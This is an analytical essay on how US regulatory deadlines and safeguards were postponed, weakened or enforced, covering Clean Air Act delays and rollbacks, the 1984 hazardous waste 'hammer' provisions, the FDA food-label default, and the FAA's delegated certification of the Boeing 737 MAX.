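The first postponement still led most carmakers to fit catalytic converters, which turn exhaust pollutants into less harmful gases. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, refused an extension in 1972, but the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back. The judges thought that shutting down a major carmaker would do more harm than a year of dirtier cars. Ruckelshaus granted a one-year extension in 1973 but set interim limits, which were stricter in California, and most companies used converters to meet them. Lead ruins converters, so the EPA made filling stations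 sell unleaded fuel. Honda had built an engine that met the original 1975 limits without a converter, which made it hard for American carmakers to claim that those limits were impossible to meet.

Later postponements brought less in return. Congress granted one in 1974, after the oil embargo, and the EPA granted another in 1975 because it feared that converters would emit sulphuric acid. By the summer of 1977, carmakers were about to start building 1978 models that would break the law. The fine was up to $10,000 per car, enough to shut down the industry, so few people believed the government would impose it. Congress postponed the deadlines again. A smaller fine might have worked better, because the government could have collected it.

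New cars emit roughly 99% less of the common pollutants than 1970 models, by the EPA's estimate. Total emissions of the six main air pollutants have fallen by more than three-quarters since 1970, even though the economy has grown several times over. The delays did harm, because a car sold in 1977 might run for another decade. But for two of the three pollutants, Congress postponed the deadline and kept the 90% target. For nitrogen oxides, it also weakened the target, and the original limit took effect 18 years later than planned.

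### New source review under George W. Bush

In 1977 Congress added a permit programme called *new source review*. New plants had to install modern pollution controls, while existing ones were exempt until their owners modified them in a way that increased emissions. Routine maintenance, which the EPA never clearly defined, did not count as a modification. *The Dismantling of Environmental Policies in the USA* (Korte and Jörgens, 2010) traces what happened when a president tried to loosen this programme.

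In 1996 the EPA's enforcement office realised that nobody had ever applied the permit programme properly, and found that refineries and coal plants had expanded for years without permits. The refineries settled, but several electricity companies refused, and the government began suing them in 1999. Korte and Jörgens report that full enforcement would have cut harmful emissions by half or more at most of these plants. Executives of the companies being sued or investigated became some of the largest donors to George W. Bush's 2000 campaign.

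Nine days after taking office, Bush set up an energy task force under Vice President Cheney. The task force recommended reviewing both the lawsuits and the programme. In January 2002 the Justice Department concluded that the lawsuits were legal and continued them. The administration then tried to change the law in two other ways.

The Clear Skies bill would have replaced new source review for power plants with tradable emission permits, cutting three pollutants by 70% by 2018. Opponents cited a National Academy of Sciences report which found that enforcing existing law would achieve more, and sooner. The bill stalled in a Senate committee because senators could not agree on whether to include carbon dioxide. Washington Monthly's *Partly Sunny* (2004) warned that gridlock over air policy could cost thousands of lives, and recalled that utilities and environmental groups had been close to a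 compromise in 2001. This was a fair objection to the opponents' argument, which assumed a level of enforcement that the administration was unlikely to deliver.

The EPA could also weaken the Act by rewriting its own rules, which did not need a vote in Congress. Jeffrey Holmstead, a former lawyer and lobbyist for the utilities, was in charge of this work. In August 2003 the EPA decided that spending of up to 20% of a unit's value would count as routine maintenance. Its enforcement office had suggested a threshold as low as 0.75%. For a unit worth $1 billion, that is the difference between $200 million and $7.5 million. Under the new rule, an owner could have rebuilt an old plant piece by piece without ever fitting modern controls. Christine Todd Whitman, the EPA administrator, had supported Clear Skies, but she resigned before the maintenance rule came out and later wrote that she could not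 have signed it.

The D.C. Circuit blocked the rule days before it was due to take effect and struck it down in March 2006. The statute applies to "any physical change" that increases emissions, and the judges held that "any" ruled out an exemption this large. They therefore based their decision on the words Congress had used in 1977 rather than on the quality of the EPA's reasons.

The same court also threw out a looser Bush rule on mercury from power plants, and ENR's *Series of Clean Air Act Actions Begin To Set New Tone* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in February 2009. This gives the following count:

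| Attempt to loosen the law | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Review the lawsuits against utilities, with a view to dropping them | Justice Department | Failed |
| Clear Skies bill | Congress | Failed |
| General changes to permit rules, 2002 | EPA | Partly survived, mainly changes first proposed under Clinton |
| 20% maintenance exemption, 2003 | EPA | Failed in court |
| Looser mercury rule | EPA | Failed in court |

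Four of the five failed outright. The maintenance rule never took effect, but the EPA's inspector general found in 2004 that it had still weakened the enforcement office's position in lawsuits and settlement talks, since companies had less reason to settle over conduct that might soon be legal. Appointments like Holmstead's made such rules possible. The later version of the study that Gravey and Jordan summarise also covers budget cuts, which are much harder to challenge in court than rules.

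In March 2003, only 35% of Americans thought the Bush administration had weakened environmental protection, while 53% saw no change. Korte and Jörgens argue that industry does best in agency rulemaking, where fewer people can block a change and the press pays less attention.

Strict reading of the statute did not always favour cleaner air. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit also struck down the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which Discover's *Screw Clean Air, I'm Going Home* called Bush's most aggressive step to reduce pollution. A few months later, the court let the rule stand until the EPA could write a replacement.

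### Congress and the California waivers

Another law, the Congressional Review Act of 1996, lets Congress cancel a recent agency rule by simple majority, avoiding the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. The agency then may not issue a similar rule unless Congress authorises it. Both the Senate's parliamentarian and Congress's own auditors advised that California's waivers did not count as rules under the Act. Republicans in Congress passed resolutions cancelling three waivers anyway, and President Trump signed them in June 2025. The best known of the three waivers let California require every new car sold from 2035 to be electric, hydrogen-powered or a plug-in hybrid. California and other states sued on the day he signed.

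The EPA then sent Congress four more waivers, covering cars, trucks and garden equipment. On 2 September 2026 Judge Beryl Howell blocked this with a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the case continues. Mindock (2026) reports in *A federal judge just suggested that EPA's Zeldin may have misled Congress* that Howell found California would probably win, and described the EPA's argument for relabelling waivers as rules as "mind-numbing word calisthenics". Shepardson (2026) reports in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* that if the administration succeeded, it would indefinitely stop California from regulating tailpipe emissions.

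### The endangerment finding

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Act. The EPA then had to decide whether emissions from new vehicles endanger the public, and in 2009 it found that they do. The Act requires emission standards once the EPA makes this *endangerment finding*, and the EPA cannot set them without it.

On 12 February 2026 the EPA rescinded its 2009 endangerment finding. At the same time, it repealed all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles (Jones Day, *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*, 2026). This openly narrowed the law on a very large scale. The EPA's central argument was that the Act gives it no role in controlling these gases (Chemnick, *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback*, 2026). A later president could have reversed Bush's maintenance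 rule by writing a new one, but if the Supreme Court accepts the EPA's reading of the Act, only Congress could restore the power to regulate.

Health and environmental groups filed challenges in the D.C. Circuit within a week. Massachusetts, California, 20 other states and many large cities followed in March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. EPA*. Jones (2026) reports in *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* that the case was still pending on 19 November.

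The challengers have themselves asked for delays. In July they asked the court to pause the case so that the EPA could redo its analysis of whether regulating vehicles would be futile. They say the EPA first relied on a draft report from a group of climate sceptics, then replaced it in the final rule with an analysis the public had never seen. Menton, a lawyer who supports the repeal, calls the complaint "beyond trivial" in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026). Menton suggested in an earlier post, *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026), that delay could leave the matter to a Democratic president in 2029. The complaint has more substance than Menton allows, because an agency has to give the public a chance to comment on the evidence it relies on, but the challengers could also be hoping to delay the case until 2029.

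Holmstead (2026), now at the law firm Bracewell, said that a quick win in the D.C. Circuit might be "the worst possible outcome" for the administration, because its officials want a Supreme Court ruling. The justices would presumably have less reason to take the case if the EPA had already won.

A second repeal removed many of the 2024 carbon limits for coal and gas power plants. Environmental groups challenged it on 17 September, and a coalition of states and cities did so on 1 October. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group that opposes the repeal, estimates that it could add 7.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and cause up to 84,000 early deaths by 2047, according to Jones.

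The EPA's position has created a problem for the oil industry. Boulder, Colorado, is suing oil companies under state law for climate damage, and the Supreme Court heard the companies' appeal on 5 October. The Justice Department took the companies' side, arguing that the Clean Air Act makes the EPA the country's main regulator of greenhouse gases. That is hard to reconcile with the EPA's claim that it has no power to regulate them. Michael Gerrard, a climate law scholar at Columbia University, told Chemnick that the government can still rely on the Constitution, but that its argument is now weaker. Federal regulation can protect firms from lawsuits, which gives some of them a reason to want the law kept.

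### The case for rollback

Supporters of the repeal argue first that Congress should make a decision this important. A court brief from the Office of Senator Ted Cruz (2026) relies on the *major questions doctrine*, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it settles a matter of great economic and political importance. The history partly supports this argument. E&E News' *Why the Clean Air Act was never a 'good fit' for climate* quotes James Milkey, a lawyer on the winning side of the 2007 case, recalling that everyone expected the ruling to lead to a new climate law. Even the carmakers asked for one. Congress never passed one, so the EPA used a statute written mainly for smog and soot. But Congress has also not taken greenhouse gases out of the Act in nearly two decades, so its inaction is weak evidence for either side.

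Supporters of repealing the endangerment finding also point to cost. The EPA says the repeal will save Americans more than $1.3 trillion and make vehicles cheaper, according to Down To Earth's *Repeal of endangerment finding is part of a systematic effort by US*. Any saving on the price of a car must be weighed against the extra fuel a less efficient one burns and the damage from its emissions. The futility argument is that American vehicles produce too small a share of world emissions for the standards to matter much. But nearly every source produces a small share of world emissions, so the same argument would excuse almost all of them.

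The case against new source review is better. In 2002 the EPA reported that the programme had prevented projects that would have made plants safer and more efficient. Stricter rules for new equipment than for old also give owners a reason to keep old plants running. Someone could accept all this and still think that a 20% exemption was the wrong remedy.

### How far the old defences held

The health-based standards have held up best. In 2024 the EPA tightened the annual limit on fine soot from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. Under Trump, the agency stopped defending the new limit and asked the D.C. Circuit to strike it down, which would have removed it without the EPA having to justify a looser one. Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule* reports that the court refused and also rejected challenges from Republican states and business groups. The judges may be wary of postponements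 too. Law360's *DC Circ. Not Fan Of EPA's Citation Habits In Methane Appeal* describes a hearing at which they seemed doubtful about how the EPA had extended deadlines for oil and gas companies to cut methane.

California's waiver fared worse. It had survived hostile administrations because later ones could restore it, but Congress designed the 2025 resolutions to prevent that. Defenders of environmental law had long relied on gridlock in Congress. Gravey and Jordan cite the political scientists Klyza and Sousa, who wrote in 2010 that these defenders had "simply to play defense". That strategy depends on their opponents needing 60 votes in the Senate, but resolutions under the Congressional Review Act need only a simple majority.

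Whether the Act continues to limit greenhouse gases from vehicles depends on the courts. Agencies must give reasons for their decisions, and the courts overturned the airbag repeal on that basis. The same requirement may help challengers contest the EPA's analysis that the vehicle standards are futile. It offers less protection against the claim that the EPA lacks authority, because judges decide for themselves what a statute means. Meanwhile, the federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles are gone, and each model year without them adds cars that will stay on the road long after any ruling.

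These defences do little to protect the EPA's ability to do its work. Daniel Fiorino, who directs the Center for Environmental Policy, describes lost expertise and the destruction of scientific capabilities at federal agencies in 2025. A citizen suit can still force the EPA to review a health standard by a certain date, but the quality of the review will depend on the scientists who remain to carry it out.

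## The 1984 US hazardous waste law and its automatic bans

When the EPA misses a deadline in the Clean Air Act, polluters can usually carry on as before until someone sues and a judge sets a new date. For hazardous waste, Congress instead wrote strict rules that would take effect automatically if the EPA was late. Lawyers call this kind of clause a *hammer provision*, and the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984 are the standard example.

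### Why Congress stopped trusting the EPA

The amendments revised the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, which covers hazardous waste from the factory that produces it to final disposal. The 1976 Act gave the EPA 18 months to write the main rules. According to *An Overview of RCRA* (Hill, 1991), the Carter administration gave the programme's funding low priority, and the EPA missed the deadline. After a citizen suit, a court ordered the agency to finish. The EPA issued the rules in three stages between February 1980 and July 1982, the last more than four years late.

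The EPA also left a large gap in the rules by exempting businesses that produced less than 1,000 kg of hazardous waste a month, because it lacked the staff to regulate them all. It promised to lower the threshold to 100 kg within two to five years, but had not done so by 1984 (Rosbe and Gulley, *The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*, 1984). So the EPA had weakened the 1976 Act by postponing and then narrowing it, without having to make a public decision to cut anything.

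Under President Reagan, the EPA delayed further rules and did little to enforce the existing ones. Its leaders were then caught up in a scandal over alleged mismanagement and political favouritism in the waste programmes. Buried chemicals had forced families from their homes at Love Canal in New York, as had dioxin at Times Beach in Missouri. In *Strengthening of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act in 1984*, Ottinger (1985) calls the passage of such a strong law under a deregulating president "a remarkable feat". Ottinger was a congressman at the time.

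*The 1984 RCRA Amendments*, by EPA lawyers Mugdan and Adler, concludes that Congress no longer trusted the agency to interpret broad instructions. Much of the law reads like agency regulations, with lists of chemicals, design requirements for landfills and dates for each step.

### How the land disposal ban worked

Most firms put their hazardous waste in landfills, open pits or deep wells, which cost less than burning or treating it. Landfills and pits eventually leak, so U.S. Congress' *The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984* (1984) declared them the "least favored method" of managing such waste. The ban worked as follows:

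1. The law set a date for each group of wastes.
2. By that date, the EPA had to set a treatment standard, meaning a level or method of treatment that would make the waste substantially less toxic or less likely to leak.
3. If the EPA set the standard, firms could still put waste in the ground after treating it.
4. If the EPA did not, the law itself banned or restricted land disposal of that waste.

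Firms could not get around a ban by storing the waste indefinitely, because the law let them store only what they needed to accumulate for proper treatment or disposal. They could ask the EPA to exempt a particular disposal method, but they had to show that nothing hazardous would escape for as long as the waste remained dangerous. Rosbe and Gulley thought this test was nearly impossible to pass.

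| Group of wastes | Date | What happened without a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Certain solvents and dioxin wastes | November 1986 | Ban |
| The "California list", including strong acids and liquids with cyanide, toxic metals or PCBs | July 1987 | Ban |
| First third of the other listed wastes | August 1988 | Landfills and pits had to meet new design rules, and the waste producer had to certify that no practical treatment was available |
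| Second third | June 1989 | The same restrictions |
| All remaining listed wastes | May 1990 | Ban |

Deep wells had a separate timetable. The EPA could also postpone a ban by up to two years if the country lacked the capacity to treat a waste, and could give an individual firm an extra year if the firm had signed a contract for new capacity. Landfills and pits that took the waste during these delays had to meet the new design rules.

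Congress set a milder automatic rule for small businesses such as dry cleaners and petrol stations. If the EPA had not issued rules for them by 31 March 1986, they would have to track their waste with official forms and send it to regulated sites. This brought more than 130,000 businesses under regulation, compared with the 60,000 that had registered in 1980.

### Who gains from delay

Suppose a firm pays $100 to bury a tonne of untreated waste, $300 to treat it to the EPA's standard and then bury it, and $1,000 to get rid of it without using land at all. These prices are invented, but they show how a hammer changes what the firm wants:

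| Firm's cost per tonne | EPA sets the standard on time | EPA is late | Court strikes the standard down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | $300 | $100 | $100 |
| Hammer provision | $300 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Under an ordinary deadline, a firm with 10,000 tonnes of waste a year saves $2 million for each year the EPA is late. If a missed deadline triggers an automatic ban, the firm loses $7 million a year instead, so it has a reason to send the EPA its data promptly and to complain if the White House holds up the rule. An administration that dislikes regulation also has a reason to finish the rule, because doing nothing leads to the strictest outcome.

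The last column assumes that the ban returns if a court strikes down the standard. Lipton (2026), in *Statutory Hammers*, argues that this is now the main advantage of hammers, because American firms have become so successful at blocking rules in court. Lipton compares two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. Congress wrote strict mortgage standards that would apply if the regulator missed its deadline. Lenders helped shape the final rules, nobody sued, and the industry later urged the Supreme Court to preserve them. For debit-card fees, Congress asked only for a "reasonable and proportional" limit, and a federal judge struck down the resulting rule in 2025.

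The mortgage example supports Lipton's argument, but the debit-card one is less convincing. Merchants, who pay the fees and wanted a lower limit on them, were the main challengers, so a strict default would have given them more reason to sue. Under the hazardous waste law, an environmental group that prefers a complete ban might likewise gain by delaying or overturning the treatment standard.

A hammer also has to be harsh enough. If the default in the example cost $250 a tonne, the firm would again prefer delay. But if the default is too harsh, firms will expect Congress to cancel it, as carmakers did with the emission fines they faced in 1977. Sylvester (2024), in *Compelling Compliance*, points out that Congress must choose a default that is unpleasant enough to make the agency act but that Congress could still accept. The penalty also has to fall on the right people. Congress once withheld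 part of some Department of Transportation offices' budget until they issued a rule, which gave the agency a reason to hurry but not industry.

### Did the EPA meet the dates?

The EPA issued its rules on time, although Rosbe and Gulley had doubted that it could keep to the schedule. The solvent and dioxin rule came out on 7 November 1986, one day before the ban would have started, and the California list rule came out on its due date, 8 July 1987. The last three rules were also on time, and the small-business rule came out a week before its deadline. The 1988 and 1989 rules left out some of the wastes due in those years, so the milder restrictions applied to those wastes until 1990.

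Agencies do much worse at meeting ordinary deadlines. Federal agencies met only 27% of the deadlines in the data from Gersen and O'Connell's *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018). Wu (2025) reports in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* that agencies finished an average of 386 days late, or 508 days for significant rules. Mastrodimos's *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* (2023) gives a higher success rate of just under 50% for 1995 to 2014, with more than 1,400 missed deadlines. The EPA missed 256 of 338 deadlines under the Clean Air Act, according to Congress's auditors.

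Ordinary deadlines still help a little. Gersen and O'Connell found that a deadline speeds up a rule by about 100 days on average; a typical rule takes 511 days. Congress sets deadlines for only about 8% of rules, usually the more important ones. Agencies facing a deadline are also more likely to issue an "interim final" rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it.

If the EPA had a 27% chance of meeting each of its five land disposal deadlines, and the deadlines were independent, the chance of meeting all five would be about 1 in 700. This calculation exaggerates the effect of the automatic bans, because an agency that has organised itself to meet the first deadline is more likely to meet the next.

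Other deadlines in the same law make a better comparison. The law set at least 44 in all. One, which had no hammer, required rules for certain underground tanks by March 1985. The EPA missed it, partly because the White House budget office held up the rules. Another, also without a hammer, gave the EPA 15 months to decide whether 17 more wastes or classes of waste were hazardous. The agency was still working on dye and pigment wastes in 2005.

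This is fairly good evidence that the hammer mattered, but it does not show how much. Congress probably attached hammers to the rules it cared about most, which the EPA might have put first anyway. The agency may also have missed some other deadlines because its staff were busy with the land disposal rules. The day after Reagan signed the law, the agency said it had already begun a programme to ban unsafe land disposal (EPA, 1984). William Ruckelshaus, who had returned to run the agency after the scandal, promised to meet the challenge. New leadership and angry members of Congress would have sped up the work even without a hammer.

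### The food label hammer

Congress used a different kind of default in the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990, which required nutrition labels on most packaged food and restricted health claims. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a year to propose rules and another year to finish them. If it missed the final deadline, its proposed rules would become binding without changes.

The FDA missed the deadline, and the proposals became final on 8 November 1992. On 2 December the agency announced agreement on better versions. It published them on 6 January 1993 and revoked the automatic rules, as FDA's *Food Labeling Regulations Implementing the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990* (1993) explains. The automatic rules never bound a food company, because the labelling requirements had not yet started to apply.

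The FDA was therefore 59 days late, a much shorter delay than usual, after considering more than 40,000 comments and completing over 20 rulemakings. It said the hammer had "fully achieved its important purpose". Magill (1995), in *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking*, largely agreed, finding that the hammer led officials to settle the main issues and strengthened the FDA against both the food industry and opponents elsewhere in the government. But the FDA had begun its own overhaul of food labels in 1989, so the agency already wanted to act. Even with the hammer, it didn't get its way on every issue. Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman, told the Los Angeles Times in *FDA Proposes That Restaurants Back Health Claims* that the White House had forced the agency to exempt restaurant menus.

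Using the agency's proposal as the default saves Congress from writing detailed rules, but it works only if the agency makes a serious proposal. A regulator who wanted a weak law could propose weak rules, miss the deadline and let them take effect without answering any criticism. The 1984 land disposal ban was safer from this because Congress wrote the default itself and the EPA could not revoke it.

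### The price of speed

Hammers force an agency to put some work ahead of everything else. According to the Congressional Research Service, Magill found that the FDA neglected other duties, left decisions to junior staff and had too little time to settle some scientific questions. Hill wrote in 1991 that the EPA's waste programme was working almost exclusively on the 1984 requirements. Wu argues that penalties for lateness suit agencies that Congress suspects of shirking, provided they have enough staff or Congress accepts that other work will suffer. Congress did suspect the EPA of shirking in 1984. For agencies that are willing but overstretched, Wu suggests rewarding them instead, by having courts review a rule less strictly if it is on time. That would help the agency finish, but people harmed by a bad rule would have less protection.

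Congress can also write a poor default. Mugdan and Adler found that the 1984 law accidentally relaxed one rule for some small businesses, letting them keep waste on site for six months instead of about four, or nine if the disposal site was far away. A hammer can produce a rule on time without providing the inspectors to enforce it, and these storage limits were hard to enforce. If a business left the date off its drums, the EPA treated that as a minor violation, and inspectors would struggle to prove how long the waste had been there.

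Both laws also let agencies delay some requirements. In 1986 the EPA postponed the ban for dioxin wastes and some solvents by two years because the country lacked treatment capacity. This was mostly a correction, since an immediate ban would have left firms with nowhere legal to send the waste. Under the 1990 food labelling law, the FDA delayed the main requirements until May 1994, using a power Congress had given it to prevent undue hardship. Congress suspended the law for dietary supplements for a year, but added a new deadline with automatic consequences if the FDA missed it. According to the Pink Sheet, an FDA official said in December 1993 that the agency fully intended to meet that deadline.

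Later legislation also loosened the land disposal ban. In 1992 the D.C. Circuit struck down part of the EPA's 1990 rule because it let firms dilute certain wastes instead of treating them properly. Congress largely reversed the ruling in 1996 by exempting many diluted wastes that firms send to regulated wastewater systems or deep wells. Supporters argued that these wastes posed little risk and that other laws already covered them. But Congress granted the exemption first and had the EPA study the risk afterward, so it is hard to call the change a correction. The threat of an automatic ban had given firms a reason to want treatment standards, but they would still benefit if Congress weakened them.

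## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

A hammer provision can force an agency to write a rule, but someone still has to check that firms follow it. For American aircraft, manufacturers' employees do much of this checking on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Between 2005 and 2018, the FAA and Congress gave them more of this work, while the safety standards remained in force. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. By March 2019, two of the jets had crashed, killing 346 people, because of software whose final version the FAA had never properly assessed.

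### What the FAA must find

Before an airliner carries passengers, it needs three approvals, as Elias (2021) explains in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*:

- **The design.** A type certificate confirms that a new design meets the safety rules, based on engineering data, inspections and tests.
- **The factory.** A production certificate confirms that the manufacturer can build the design safely and reliably.
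- **Each aircraft.** An airworthiness certificate confirms that a finished plane matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

A manufacturer can change an approved aircraft design without applying for a new type certificate. The FAA instead amends the existing certificate and focuses its review on the changes. These generally have to meet current rules, though the FAA can waive some rules if the manufacturer shows that the design is equally safe. The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth model derived from it.

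### From individual engineers to whole companies

Congress has let the government delegate this work to private people for over 70 years. A delegated finding on a new design goes roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer submits a plan that lists the relevant rules and how it will show that the design meets each one.
2. The FAA decides which findings to make itself and which to delegate.
3. Company engineers carry out the tests and analysis.
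4. For a delegated item, another employee of the same company reviews the work on the FAA's behalf and signs that it complies.
5. The FAA issues the certificate, relying partly on those signatures.

Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at a company, and they dealt directly with FAA specialists. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) shifted to authorising whole organisations. It made more companies eligible, allowed them to take on more tasks, and had the FAA supervise a company's procedures as a system. The company now chose the people who signed approvals, and they reported to its managers. Boeing received its authorisation in 2009.

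Congress then pushed the FAA to delegate more. A 2012 law required the agency to find ways to streamline certification and cut its cost, according to the repair-station trade group ARSA (2012). A law of 5 October 2018 went much further. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* record, it ordered the FAA to "delegate fully" every function in a company's approved manual, unless an inspection or investigation showed that safety required a limit. If the FAA did limit a function, it had to help the company regain full authority. The agency therefore had to justify checking something itself, when previously it had to justify letting the company do so.

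Congress put these clauses in a long bill to renew the FAA's powers, and few people outside the industry noticed. They came too late to affect the certification of the MAX. Congress passed them 24 days before the first crash, when legislators evidently thought the FAA was delegating too little.

### The case for delegation

There are serious arguments for delegation. Boeing's engineers usually know more about a new system than anyone the FAA could hire, and certifying an airliner requires thousands of separate findings. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. When the 2005 rule came out, GAMA (2005), which represents makers of small aircraft and business jets, called it "a win-win situation" that would free the FAA to supervise more efficiently.

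American airlines also had an excellent safety record, with only one passenger death in an accident between early 2009 and the MAX crashes. Delegation had been routine for decades, so this record is good evidence that it can work. It is weaker evidence for the 2005 version, because most of the aircraft flying in those years had been certified under the older system, and because pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers deserve much of the credit.

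Supporters add that a manufacturer has a strong reason to avoid a crash, and the MAX crashes did cost Boeing more than $20 billion. But a manager who is behind schedule feels the effects of a delay immediately, while a crash may never happen.

### How MCAS got through

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. It tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

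Originally, MCAS worked only in extreme high-speed turns. It activated only when sensors showed both a high *angle of attack* (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and a high g-force, and it could tilt the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In early 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the g-force requirement and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now trigger MCAS in ordinary flight, and the software could activate again each time the pilots corrected it.

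How closely anyone examined this depended on how serious Boeing judged a failure to be. The rules allow less harmful failures to happen more often. The last column shows the usual limits applied to a hypothetical fleet of 350 jets, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

| Class of failure | Maximum frequency | What the fleet could expect |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Once in 100,000 flight hours | About 10 a year |
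| Hazardous | Once in 10 million | About one in 10 years |
| Catastrophic | Once in 1 billion | About one in 1,000 years |

Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major" in normal flight and "hazardous" in extreme turns. A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out the design, because MCAS relied on one sensor and no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. Boeing chose the lower ratings because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a broken sensor would trigger. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, but the agency did not hear of it until after the crashes.

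The FAA delegated about a third of the certification plans to Boeing at first and almost nine in ten by late 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. These included the work on MCAS. The FAA's test pilots knew that Boeing had made the software more powerful, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training told the inspector general that they did not. In March 2016 a Boeing pilot asked the training officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed, with the older, weaker version in mind.

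Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator sessions to fly the MAX.

### The crashes and the inquiries

On 28 October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose of a Lion Air MAX down because a newly fitted sensor was giving false readings. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings but not the use of the cut-off switches. The next day the same plane took off with a different crew, who countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX. The plane crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

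In December 2018, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. It still let the jets keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the MAX for 20 months.

The longest congressional inquiry into the 737 MAX produced *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. It blames Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by an FAA that had grown too close to the company. Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the certification complied with FAA regulations. The committee largely accepted this but concluded that the system needed repair if two planes of a compliant model could crash within five months.

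Other inquiries disagreed about how far to blame delegation. A joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently, partly because separate groups had received the information in fragments. But a special committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that the FAA should keep delegating. Republicans on the House committee called the staff report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The airlines had also made mistakes. Investigators rejected photographs supposedly documenting the repair of the Lion Air sensor because the photographs showed a different plane.

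Delegation was not the only cause, and the FAA might have missed the danger anyway, since Boeing had not told FAA engineers about the redesign. But many of the people best placed to raise the alarm worked for Boeing. Of the employees who acted for the FAA and responded to a 2016 internal survey, 39% said they had felt undue pressure. Even an honest engineer may hesitate to delay a company's most important product if they depend on that company for promotion.

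### What Congress restored in 2020

The crashes ended a long period in which Congress had mostly wanted certification to go faster. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but made several changes:

- It repealed the order to "delegate fully", along with targets for speeding up certification.
- It gave the FAA a say in whom a manufacturer of large aircraft chooses to act on its behalf.
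- It made it unlawful to harass or threaten these employees, or to give them other work that conflicts with their certification duties.
- It assigned FAA specialists to advise and monitor them, and barred both the company and the FAA from stopping the two sides from talking.
- It banned manufacturers from offering buyers discounts linked to pilot training before the FAA has decided what training is necessary.

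The fourth change matters most for a case like MCAS, because it partly restores the direct contact that the 2005 rule weakened. Other parts of the law are weaker. The FAA is required to audit each authorised company only once every seven years, and Boeing took less than six years to get the MAX from launch to certification. Congress also authorised only $3 million a year for the FAA's review of company certifiers, according to the U.S. Code.

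Some provisions depend on the FAA acting promptly. The law gave the agency 30 days to set up an expert panel on the safety culture of airliner manufacturers, but the agency took about two years. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's executives and its workforce had very different views of how well the safety culture was working. The law also requires manufacturers to use realistic assumptions about how fast pilots react, which addresses the central mistake with MCAS. Under the U.S. Code, however, this requirement takes effect only the day after the FAA issues regulations on it. Unlike a hammer provision, which penalizes delay, this arrangement postpones the requirement for as long as the FAA delays the regulations.

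### The crew-alerting deadline

One part of the 2020 law did set a fixed date: from 27 December 2022, the FAA could not certify an airliner design without a modern crew-alerting system, which ranks warnings by urgency to help pilots decide what to deal with first. The 737 was the only Boeing airliner still in production without one. In 2014 the FAA had excused the MAX from parts of its alerting rule, after Boeing estimated that full compliance would cost more than $10 billion.

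Boeing had expected to certify two more versions, the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10, before the deadline. When it fell behind, it asked Congress for an exemption and said it might cancel the MAX 10. AVweb's *Congress Smooths MAX 10, 7 Certifications* reports that Boeing argued all MAX versions should have the same alerts. The argument has some merit, because pilots often switch between versions and could confuse two sets of warnings. Relatives of the crash victims opposed the exemption.

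Congress granted the exemption in a government funding bill that became law on 29 December 2022, two days after the deadline. It covers every design whose maker had applied for certification before the 2020 law passed. Legislators removed the consequence of missing the deadline because it was so severe, as they had done with the car emission fines of 1977.

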